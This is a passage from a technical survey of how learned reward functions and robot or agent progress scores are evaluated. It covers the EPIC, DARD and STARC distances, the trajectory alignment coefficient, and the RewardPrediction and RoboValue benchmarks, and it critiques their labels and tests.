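The rows with impossible steps are the strongest evidence for the objection. When the training data included the kind of steps that EPIC queries, the EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls, while the agents' return hardly changed. In Reacher, the preference reward also has a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the regression reward does, though agents trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, which is little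 indication of how much worse the agents trained on the preference reward would be.

EPIC's behaviour can be defended, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is later used, and Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would still apply there. DARD assumes that the dynamics stay roughly the same. It also does poorly where neighbouring steps have similar rewards, as when a robot moves a tiny distance per step and its reward depends smoothly on position. The comparison then picks up mostly noise, as happened in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on regret for DARD.

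### What STARC proves about EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked which distances really limit the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Gleave is one of the paper's authors. Its answer depends on how one measures regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) the same under R₂. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

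$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2).$$

The bracketed term is the range of returns that policies can earn, so the inequality limits the fraction of that range an agent can lose. A distance is complete if it also gives a lower bound of the same form, so that a large distance guarantees that some change of policy that does not lower the return under R₂ would substantially reduce the return under R₁.

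They prove three things about EPIC, for the version that uses the same distributions of states and actions in both steps:

- EPIC does bound regret in absolute terms. The loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at most a constant times the size of R₁, measured by its L₂ norm, times the EPIC distance. This extends Gleave and colleagues' theorem from best policies to any pair of policies that R₂ ranks in that order.
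- EPIC is not sound, whatever the dynamics and starting states. No constant makes the bound work relative to the range of achievable returns.
- EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. Some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance although they rank all policies identically under any dynamics.

The first two results are compatible because a reward function can contain huge numbers that hardly affect any policy's return. In the three-state example, suppose one reward gives 1 for each step ending in C, another gives −1, and both add 1,000 for the impossible jump from A to C. The shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is about 0.002. But starting from B, the best policy for the second reward never enters C, so it earns none of the 10 available under the first. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because the 1,000 makes the norm of the reward very large.

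Skalse and colleagues proposed their own distances, the STARC metrics, which are both sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their canonical form removes potential shaping. It also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states when its expected value is the same, because these differences cannot affect any policy. For example, if a slippery move succeeds with probability 0.8, earning 1 for success is equivalent to earning 0.8 for each attempt. A STARC metric is therefore zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also proved that DARD is not complete in some environments, because impossible transitions can still affect it.

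The practical advantage is smaller than the theoretical one. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. In Reacher, where the distance must be estimated from samples, the estimate between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, so the shaped copy was still correctly ranked as closer to the true reward, but the estimates could not be used in a regret bound.

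### Comparing rankings of trajectories

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a true reward function to compare with, and outside a benchmark there usually isn't one. People can often say which of two attempts they prefer, however. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such preferences in the trajectory alignment coefficient. For each pair of trajectories that a person has ranked, they check whether the reward function gives the preferred one a higher return. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties:

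$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}} .$$

P is the number of pairs that the person's ranking and the reward function's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

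In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Ranking only the guaranteed outcomes cannot show that the penalty for crashing is too small, because the reward function puts those three in the right order and would score 1.

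Positive rescaling never changes the coefficient. Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve it only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. In the three-state example, walking from A to C and staying there has a return of 9 under the original reward, while walking from C to B and staying there has a return of 0. Under the shaped reward, the returns are −2 and 0, so the order reverses. The theorem also assumes that trajectories never end. In short recordings, the potential of the final state also affects the shaped return, and shaping reverses the order of going to C and going to A even when each trajectory is a single step from B.

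The coefficient seems to help people choose rewards. When eleven practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid task, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another eleven the harder task of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when their designers had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The paper also uses the coefficient as a training loss. A reward trained this way must be tested on preferences that were not used to train it.

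No theorem connects a high coefficient to low regret. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the connection in a racing game with up to 400 preferences. It found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred, but only above a certain number of preferences. The paper's main experiments had collected at most 40, probably too few for the coefficient to help. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) collects no preferences. It generates a series of policies, each better than the last, and checks whether a reward function ranks them in that order. It reports better results than existing measures on grid and continuous control tasks.

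A researcher may prefer to compare rankings even when the true reward is available. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (September 2026) used the coefficient to judge rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic. The usual method is to train a policy on each learned reward and measure its return under the true one. They rejected it because training any policy in these simulators takes a lot of computation (a single insulin attempt lasts 5,760 steps), and finding the best policy is intractable. Training a policy also tests only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, whereas the coefficient covers good, mediocre and bad trajectories.

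They used both rewards to rank 500 trajectories with the same starting state. On one insulin objective, a reward function that a language model wrote from a detailed description of the true one scored 0.21. Their own method fitted a reward to preferences that a language model expressed based on the same description, and that reward scored 0.84.

All 500 trajectories came from successive stages of training on the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward might earn it through behavior that appears in none of those trajectories, as agents trained on Mirage did, and the coefficient would not show this.

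## RewardPrediction: progress scores in household and web tasks

EPIC compares a learned reward with a true one at every step, but most text tasks provide only a success or failure result at the end. RewardPrediction, a benchmark released in March 2026, uses elapsed time to fill in the missing step-by-step rewards, so a step halfway through a successful attempt counts as half the task done. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* introduced both the benchmark and StateFactory, a method for scoring progress, so the same team built the benchmark and one of the methods ranked on it.

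### How a step gets its label

The benchmark contains 1,227 pairs of trajectories, each with one success and one failure. ALFWorld supplies 336 pairs, WebShop 300, BlocksWorld (stacking coloured blocks) 250, ScienceWorld (experiments in simulated rooms) 191 and TextWorld (computer-generated text adventures) 150. The successful trajectories are expert demonstrations, which in WebShop come from human shoppers.

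Step t of an expert run with T steps gets the label t/T. The researchers then add up to three random steps at the ends of the run, so that the step number no longer gives the label exactly. A random step keeps the environment's own reward, normally 0 before the task is done and 1 afterwards. In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to put a hot potato on the dining table:

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
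| Go to countertop 3 | 0.17 |
| Take the potato | 0.33 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.50 |
| Heat the potato | 0.67 |
| Go to the dining table | 0.83 |
| Put the potato on the table | 1.00 |
| Go to the toaster (random step) | 1.00 |

A failed run consists of random actions, and every step in it scores 0. The researchers discard any random run that matches part of an expert demonstration. In eight of the nine pairs they publish, the failed and successful runs are the same length, so length does little to distinguish them.

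ScienceWorld seems to be an exception. In the published example, the agent has to find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. The labels follow the game's built-in score. They jump from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, then stay at 0.75 for six steps while it picks up the wolf and carries it through the building. The matching random run gets 0.08 for opening a door.

### From EPIC to a correlation

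EPIC's canonical form exists to cancel potential shaping, but it becomes trivial when a reward depends only on the state reached. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, work through this case. All the averages in the canonical form are then the same number, and two of them cancel:

$$C(R)(s') = R(s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R] = R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R].$$

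The distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2) can use the Pearson correlation ρ between the raw predicted and reference scores, because subtracting a constant does not affect a correlation. If the scores are uncorrelated, D is about 0.707.

A progress label fits this case if the state includes the history, because an agent can stand in the same kitchen at two different points in a run. Offset and scale still don't matter, so a predictor whose scores rise evenly from 0.40 to 0.50 over a successful run is as good as one whose scores rise evenly from 0 to 1.

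The correlation within a failed run is undefined because the labels are all 0 and have no variance. Readers can roughly infer how the benchmark handles such runs from the published results for a monotonic baseline. This baseline gives step t of T the score t/T in every run, including failed ones, and its average distance is 0.540.

Leaving out the failed runs cannot produce that figure. On the potato run above, the baseline's correlation with the labels is 0.99 and its distance is 0.08. Treating an undefined correlation as zero does not fit the results either. Half of the runs would then have a distance of 0.707 regardless of the predictions, so no average could fall below 0.354, but several methods have lower averages.

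Pooling the steps of successful and failed runs before computing the correlation fits well. For long runs, the baseline's score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label equals x in half of the steps and 0 in the other half. The covariance is 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24 and the variances are 1/12 and 5/48, so

$$\rho=\frac{1/24}{\sqrt{(1/12)(5/48)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.447,\qquad D\approx 0.526 .$$

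With runs of six steps the result is 0.547, and the reported 0.540 lies between the two.

If the steps are pooled, the averages depend heavily on how well a predictor distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. A predictor that gives 1 to every step of a successful run and 0 to every step of a failed one does not track progress at all, yet its distance would be 0.34 for long runs and 0.30 for runs of six steps. The baseline does far worse because it cannot identify failed runs, even though it tracks progress almost perfectly within successful ones.

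### The scores

The supervised models in the table are copies of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of the five environments, the researchers trained one copy on 35,000 pairs of trajectories, using a loss that is lower when the model scores the preferred trajectory higher. They trained a sixth copy on the pairs from all five environments. The second row shows each single-environment model's distance in the environment it was trained on. The third row shows, for each environment, the average distance of the four models trained on the other environments.

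| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic baseline | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Supervised, same environment | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.242 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.287 |
| Supervised, other environment | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| Supervised, all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
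| Language-model judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

A supervised model usually does worse outside its training environment than the monotonic baseline, which just counts steps. Its distance is larger than the baseline's in 16 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with an unfamiliar test environment. The model trained on WebShop has distances of 0.707, 0.706 and 0.707 on ALFWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld, so its output has practically no linear relation to the labels there. The paper's explanation is that these models learn the surface patterns of one domain instead of a general notion of progress.

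The model trained on all five environments has the best average in the table, so a model of this size can learn the five tasks together. But it was trained on every environment it is tested on, so its average is a poor guide to how well it would do in a new one. In WebShop, it did worse than the model trained only on shopping (0.285 against 0.242, where lower is better).

The language-model judge needs no training. GPT-OSS-20B reads the task and the full history of actions and observations, then gives a progress score from 0 to 100. Asking Qwen3-14B to reason before scoring reduced the average distance from 0.424 to 0.349.

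One existing critic, VLWM-critic, had an average distance of 0.738, which is worse than if its scores had no correlation with the true ones. Its distance of 0.896 on TextWorld corresponds to a correlation of about −0.61. Flipping the sign of its output would reduce that distance to about 0.44, so its scores do contain relevant information, but in the wrong direction.

### How StateFactory computes its score

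StateFactory also uses GPT-OSS-20B, but to describe the state rather than to output a number. At each step, the model turns the latest observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a potato whose location is "in hand" and whose temperature is "hot". It keeps earlier facts about objects that are out of sight and drops anything irrelevant to the task.

The model writes a second list in the same format, describing the conditions that must hold when the task is complete. Under the prompt's rules, it may not include steps that it only thinks are necessary, such as opening the microwave. Later, it may add a goal only if the task specifies a sequence ("first do A, then do B"). It may also replace a general description such as "a CD" with the particular CD it has found.

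A small embedding model then compares the lists. It turns each phrase into a vector, and the similarity of two phrases is the similarity of their vectors. With K objects in the goal list, the score is

$$\hat r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\;\Big[\text{sim}(\text{name}_k,\text{name}_i)\times \text{average similarity of attributes}\Big],$$

where i runs over the objects seen so far. Suppose the potato is hot but still in the agent's hand, and the similarity between "in hand" and "on the dining table" is 0.2. The attributes average (1 + 0.2)/2, so the score is 0.6. A hot mug already on the table would match both attributes, but if "mug" and "potato" have a similarity of 0.3, it scores only 0.3.

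Much of the result comes from splitting up the text this way. Comparing raw observations with the goal gave an average distance of 0.57. Keeping only the relevant sentences reduced it to 0.43, grouping those sentences by object lowered it to 0.35, and separating the attributes brought it to 0.30.

StateFactory's lead over the judge is narrow, however, and depends on the language model. The judge is better in BlocksWorld and TextWorld. With GPT-OSS-20B set to low reasoning effort, StateFactory's average distance is 0.36, worse than the judge's 0.324. With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory's distance rises to 0.58, worse than the monotonic baseline and much worse than asking the same model for a score directly. The researchers also chose the embedding model by comparing five candidates on this benchmark, with distances from 0.30 to 0.45. Choosing on the test data favours StateFactory somewhat, which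 matters because its lead over the judge is only 0.025.

### Using the score to choose actions

The paper also tests whether the score helps an agent choose actions. It extends ReAct, a common way of prompting a language model to write out a thought before each action. In the extended version, the model first picks three promising actions (five in ScienceWorld). StateFactory then predicts the state after each one and computes the gain in score, minus a penalty for repetition. The agent sees these gains before it chooses.

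| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% |

The ALFWorld percentages correspond to 46 and 75 successes in the 134 games set in unfamiliar rooms, so the gain is too large to be luck. But the extended agent also gets a shortlist, lookahead and a penalty for going in circles, and the comparison with plain ReAct can't separate their effects from the effect of the score's quality. An agent that often gets stuck in loops could gain a good deal from the penalty alone. Running the same procedure with the judge's scores, or with random ones, would show how much StateFactory's accuracy contributes.

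The agent also compares changes in progress, whereas the benchmark's labels measure the level of progress, and a small error in the level can reverse the sign of a change. For example, a ten-step run might have labels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a predictor might be alternately 0.06 too high and 0.06 too low, giving scores that start 0.16, 0.14, 0.36, 0.34. The distance on this run is 0.10, lower than any figure in the table of scores, yet five of the nine changes in the predicted score are negative, even though the expert makes progress at every step.

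### Elapsed time is not value

The labels are reasonable if the expert wastes no moves and actions never fail, because t/T then measures how much of the shortest route the agent has completed. One BlocksWorld task starts with red on orange on blue and asks for red on blue on orange. The expert spends the first four of its eight steps taking the tower apart and doesn't satisfy any part of the goal until the sixth. A score that counts satisfied goals therefore stays at 0 for the first five steps, while the labels correctly increase as the agent gets closer. StateFactory also compares the current state with the goal, which may partly explain its weak result in BlocksWorld.

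The argument fails when the agent has to search. Suppose a potato is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, the agent has time to open three, and it always finishes the task once it has the potato. Its chance of success is 0.75 at the start. In one successful run of eight steps, the potato is in the third cupboard:

| Step | Label | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First cupboard is empty | 0.13 | 0.67 |
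| 2. Second cupboard is empty | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3. Third cupboard holds the potato | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 8. Hot potato is on the table | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label rises after each empty cupboard, while the true value falls. A critic that perfectly predicted the chance of success at all eight steps would have a distance of 0.38 from the labels on this run, which is worse than the judge's average.

Wasted steps also change the labels of later steps. In the potato run at the start of this section, the label is 0.33 when the agent has the potato in hand and four steps remain. If the agent had first spent four steps looking in the wrong places, the label at that point would be 0.60, with four steps still remaining. In one WebShop example, a shopper looking for black sandals searches, clicks through three more pages of results, and has a label of 0.57 before opening any product.

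*ProgRM* (2025), on agents that operate phone apps, rejects t/T labels for the same reason. It instead compares successful runs of the same task and extracts the longest sequence of actions they share, called a recipe. The κ-th action in a recipe of length L gets the label κ/L, and any step between recipe actions keeps the label of the most recent one. Opening an empty cupboard would then not raise the label. A failed run can get partial credit for the part of the recipe it completed.

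A recipe can give too low a score to a run that completes the task by a different route. Suppose every recorded success used the potato from the countertop, and a new agent finds another one in the fridge. If actions have to match exactly, the new run matches only two of the recipe's six steps, going to the microwave and going to the table. Going to the table is the fifth step, so the label stops at 5/6, or 0.83, although the task is complete. *ProgRM* reduces this problem by allowing partial matches between actions and keeping a separate recipe for each group of similar runs, but a route that no recorded run took can still score too low.

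Another option is to let a language model decide what counts as progress. In the phone-agent system of *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), a judge lists the necessary sub-goals and counts how many the agent reached. The score for a whole attempt is

$$R=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{sub-goals reached}}{\text{sub-goals necessary}}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{sub-goals necessary}}{\text{steps taken}} .$$

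The first term gives no credit for elapsed time, and the second penalises detours. With six necessary sub-goals, a perfect six-step attempt scores 1 and a successful ten-step attempt scores 0.8. The second term needs a cap, because without one an agent that reaches two of the six sub-goals and gives up after two steps scores 1.67.

A judge is also more reliable when it knows how the attempt ended. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in WebShop by having an agent estimate its progress before each action. In the guided version, the agent's prompt included earlier attempts that the same model had scored for progress afterwards, knowing the outcome. The control used the same attempts with random percentages and invented reasons.

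| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Direct estimate | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Guided by marked attempts | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Guided by randomly marked attempts | 57.8% | 45.3% |

In one case, the direct estimate was 80% because the agent mistook an available colour for one it had already selected, while the guided estimate was 45%. The control shows that some of the benefit, and more than half of it for GPT-5.1, comes simply from seeing other attempts. These results are success rates, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the estimates are.

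### Failures that are too easy

The failed runs in RewardPrediction are also much easier to recognise than the failures of a trained agent. In one, the task is to buy black sandals with an ankle strap, but the random run searches for plant-based food and clicks through flavours of jerky. A predictor can give this run a low score just because its words do not match the task's. The filter makes failed runs even easier to tell apart from expert runs, because it discards the random runs that look most like an expert's.

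A competent agent fails in less obvious ways, such as buying the right sandals in the wrong colour or putting the potato on the table without heating it. A reward model used in training has to judge many attempts like these, and a low distance on RewardPrediction is weak evidence that it can.

Adding such near misses to the benchmark would require a different way of labelling failures. An agent that serves the potato cold may begin exactly as the expert did, by going to the countertop and taking the potato. The two runs would then have identical histories, but this step would be labelled 0.33 in the successful run and 0 in the failed one, so no predictor could match both labels.

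## RoboValue: test recordings that expose faulty progress scores

RoboValue, a robotics benchmark from late 2026, uses realistic mistakes that human operators staged, unlike RewardPrediction, whose failed runs consist of random actions. Most of RoboValue's tests check only whether a model's score moves in the right direction, so they don't need a reference value for each step.

### Recordings of staged mistakes

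Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 2,792 test trajectories for *RoboValue*, showing two-armed robots performing 35 tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. The tasks include making toast, folding clothes and laying out a tea set. An operator steered the arms with virtual-reality controllers while cameras on the robot's head and wrists recorded the scene. The team marked by hand when each subtask starts and ends, when an error begins, and when it becomes clear whether a correction has worked.

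In one simulated task, a robot holds a pen holder with one arm and inserts four pens with the other. Of the recordings, 75 are successful, and in 40 of these the robot inserts the pens in alternative orders. Another 65 each contain one of five staged errors, such as dropping the second pen. After the error, the robot carries on with an empty gripper, picks the pen up and inserts it, or tries to pick it up and fails. The operators matched the beginnings of these three versions wherever possible, so a model has to judge what happens after the error.

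RoboValue does not include values estimated from repeated rollouts. On a real robot, someone would have to reset the scene by hand before each rollout, and the values would hold for only one policy. Liu and colleagues use "value model" loosely, for any model that scores how well an attempt satisfies its goal or advances towards it. Some of the models they test output a percentage, and others output a log probability or the number of seconds remaining. The tests therefore rely mainly on the order and direction of scores, not on their scale.

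### A perfect score for counting time

Of 23 earlier robot benchmarks and test suites that Liu and colleagues compare, 16 use value-order correlation (VOC). Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced it together with a scoring method called Generative Value Learning. They define the value of frame t in an expert video of T frames as t/T, the same elapsed-time convention as in RewardPrediction. VOC is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames:

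$$\text{VOC}=\text{rank correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big).$$

The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1. Because it uses only ranks, it isn't lowered when the robot works faster in some parts of the task than in others. It suits tasks whose steps have one natural order, and Ma and colleagues warn that it may not work for tasks such as wiping or stirring, where the same views recur.

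VOC's main flaw is that a program that ignores the video and outputs the frame number gets a perfect score. Ma and colleagues found that a real model can behave in much the same way. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts images as well as text, to estimate how complete a task was in each frame. When the frames arrived in order, the model's estimates rose steadily whether or not the attempt succeeded, producing what they call "inflated VOC scores".

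Generative Value Learning avoids this by shuffling the frames, so the model has to score them from their content. It still shows the model the first frame as an anchor, because many videos would look plausible backwards. With shuffled frames, the median VOC on 250 two-armed household tasks was 0.12, or 0.37 when the prompt included one example. These figures are not comparable with the much higher ones in RoboValue, where models see the frames in order. Shuffling requires a complete recording, so the method doesn't suit a robot that needs a score while it is still working.

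In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show how little VOC can reveal about failures. They trained three versions of a reward model and tested them on new robots and scenes. Besides VOC, they measured how well each version's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
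| Plus comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both columns are correlations with a maximum of 1. The ranking correlation doubled while VOC hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at VOC would have had no reason to prefer the third version.

### Playing the recording backwards

RoboValue's Cycle-VOC plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. In the second half, pens leave the holder and return to the table, so the score should fall even though time is still passing. Cycle-VOC is the average of two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second.

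A five-frame recording becomes the frame sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A time counter outputs 1 to 9 for this sequence. The correlation between its outputs and the frame numbers is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

Liu and colleagues ran four artificial scorers through every test to see what each test can detect. One outputs random numbers, one always outputs 0.5, and one counts elapsed time. The fourth, the oracle, follows the hand-made marks. Its score rises by the same amount for each completed subtask, falls to zero after an error and rises again during a correction. A high score on a test is weak evidence of understanding if a scorer that doesn't use the video also does well on it.

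The table compares these scorers with five models. TOPReward-32B scores a video by the log probability that a general vision-language model assigns to "True" as the answer to whether the robot has completed the task. Robometer-4B is Liang and colleagues' model, RynnValue-4B predicts the time remaining, and Flora learned from graded outcomes of robot attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose OpenAI model. All scores are multiplied by 100 and, unless stated otherwise, come from the standard robots and scenes.

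| Scorer | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | −0.38 | 1.54 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time counter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.19 | 81.74 | −23.89 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 90.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 |

TOPReward-32B has a high VOC of 93.59, but its Cycle-VOC of 25.32 implies a correlation of about −43 in the backward half. Its score usually kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. The problem varies a lot by task. On making toast, its VOC is 97.25 and its Cycle-VOC is 3.58, almost the same as for a time counter. On a stacking toy, its VOC is 98.98 and its Cycle-VOC is 89.04.

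A high Cycle-VOC can also be misleading. A model that scores each image separately gives a frame the same score in both directions, so its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC. For example, LIV, an older model that measures how well a single image matches the instruction, scored 8.33 on both.

Memory-VOC detects such models. It applies the VOC formula to successful recordings in which similar views recur at different stages. In one task, number cards show how many times the robot must press two red buttons. The scene looks much the same after the first press as after the third, so the model has to remember earlier presses. Robometer-4B and RynnValue-4B receive earlier frames but score poorly, while the time counter again scores 100.

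Cycle-VOC and Memory-VOC are useful together because a time counter fails the first and a model without memory is likely to fail the second. Only Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol do well on both among the models in the table. GPT-6.1 Sol had some help from its prompt, which instructed it to keep credit for completed work and to lower its estimate if the robot undid that work. Those instructions describe the two tests almost exactly, and Liu and colleagues do not report the model's scores without them.

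### The same video with a different instruction

Success accuracy tests whether a model's final score separates successful attempts from failed ones. The final score is the average over the last 2% of a recording. For each task, the test pairs every success with every failure and computes the share of pairs in which the success scores higher. Ties count as wrong, so a constant scorer gets 0 and a random one about 50. This rule penalizes models with coarse scales, such as RoboReward-4B, which can output only five levels and has a success accuracy of 28.10.

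A model could separate successes from failures without using the instruction, for example by checking whether the scene looks tidy at the end. Liu and colleagues therefore test the same successful video with its original instruction and with altered ones. They measure how much the score rises from the start of the video to the end, and the model passes if the rise is largest with the original instruction.

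In the easier version, the altered instructions come from other tasks. In the harder version, they are four small edits of the original instruction. For making toast, the edits replace the bread with wooden coasters, leave the lever up, put the slices beside the toaster, or ask for exactly one slice. The original has to score higher than all four, so guessing succeeds about 20% of the time.

| Scorer | Success accuracy | Instructions from other tasks | Edited instructions |
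|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.34 | 9.85 | 21.45 |
| Time counter | 51.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 86.36 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.29 | 82.00 | 29.29 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.12 | 83.74 | 56.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 70.44 | 46.72 |
| Flora | 89.95 | 81.61 | 69.52 |

Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B, a preview release, predicts how much progress separates two moments. Its score of 1.23 on edited instructions is far below chance, which suggests a problem other than bad guessing. A model that ignores the instruction predicts the same progress for the original and edited versions, and these ties count as failures. When Liu and colleagues changed only the object in the instruction, 72% of this model's comparisons were exact ties.

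The model also receives images from a successful demonstration, which stay the same when the instruction changes. In the test, the images therefore show one goal while the instruction describes another, and the model's score follows the images. This may do little harm if the operator always supplies a matching demonstration. It would matter if someone used one demonstration for several similar requests, or wanted the model to detect that the robot had fetched the wrong object.

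Robometer-4B has the opposite pattern. It produced no ties, and it usually scores the correct instruction above one from an entirely different task, but it often scores an instruction with one wrong detail above the correct one. For most models, changes of object are the hardest to detect. Flora scores the original instruction above one with a changed object 80.82% of the time, against 99.29% for a changed constraint such as the number of slices.

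The scores behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On the 13 simulated tasks with edited instructions, Flora averages 60, with scores ranging from 0 for folding clothes to 100 for five tasks. If these tasks are a sample of those a robot might face, the average has a standard error of about 11 points. More recordings of the same 13 tasks would hardly reduce that error.

In a separate test, models describe the current subtask in words. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then estimates how likely each subtask on a list is to match the description. Gemini 4 Argon scores highest at 53.90, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 47.48. Flora's captioning model scores only 19.38, although Flora's scoring model tracks progress well.

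### Dropped pens and failed corrections

For failure location, the test finds the largest drop in a model's score and takes the peak just before it as the predicted start of the error. A filter ignores minor reversals. The test then measures the gap between the predicted and marked start as a percentage of the recording's length, so lower is better. If the score never drops, the model receives the largest gap possible for that recording.

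Random numbers give an average error of 32.18% of the recording's length, and 12 of the 17 models tested without a demonstration do worse. Flora has the lowest error of the 17 at 25.46%, or about 15 seconds in a one-minute recording. Some models' scores drop at the failure but drop even further at another moment. In one example, the score of RoboFAC, a model trained to explain robot failures, fell near the actual failure but had fallen further earlier, during normal work. Its predicted start of the failure was off by 45% of the recording.

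The recovery test uses the three versions of each staged error. In all three, the score should fall during the error. If the robot continues without trying to correct the error, the score should not rise overall in the period that follows. If it attempts a correction, the score should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if the correction works and fall if it doesn't.

To decide whether a score rises or falls within a stage, the test compares every earlier moment with every later one. Let R be the sum of all the increases and F the sum of all the decreases, with each pair weighted by the lengths of time that its two samples represent. The result is

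$$\text{trend}=\frac{R-F}{R+F}.$$

With equal weights and scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the increases over the six pairs add up to 0.7 and the decreases to 0.3, so the trend is 0.4. The test counts this stage as rising, even though the score fell at first. A brief drop in response to a failure therefore earns no credit if the score soon rebounds.

RoboValue counts a recording as correct only if the progress score moves in the right direction at every stage. A random scorer has a 1/4 chance of this on recordings where the robot carries on, which have two stages, and a 1/8 chance on each of the two kinds of correction, which have three. These chances average 1/6, or 16.67%, close to the measured random score of 16.83%. RoboFAC scores highest among models that aren't given a demonstration, at 33.80%, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B reaches 38.75% with a demonstration.

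Those results look less impressive compared with another artificial scorer that Liu and colleagues did not include, one whose score falls steadily from start to finish. It would pass every recording in which the robot carries on and none of the others, for a total of 33.33, which is higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's 32.53 and Flora's 26.50. Other tests would expose this scorer, since it would get −100 on VOC, but the recovery score should not be used on its own.

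The separate stages are more informative. The table shows how often, in percent, each model's score went in the right direction during failed corrections.

| Model | Falls at the error | Rises during the attempt | Falls when the attempt fails | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 73.8 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 38.4 |
| RoboFAC | 72.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 | 36.2 |
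| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.5 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 31.5 |
| Flora | 61.5 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
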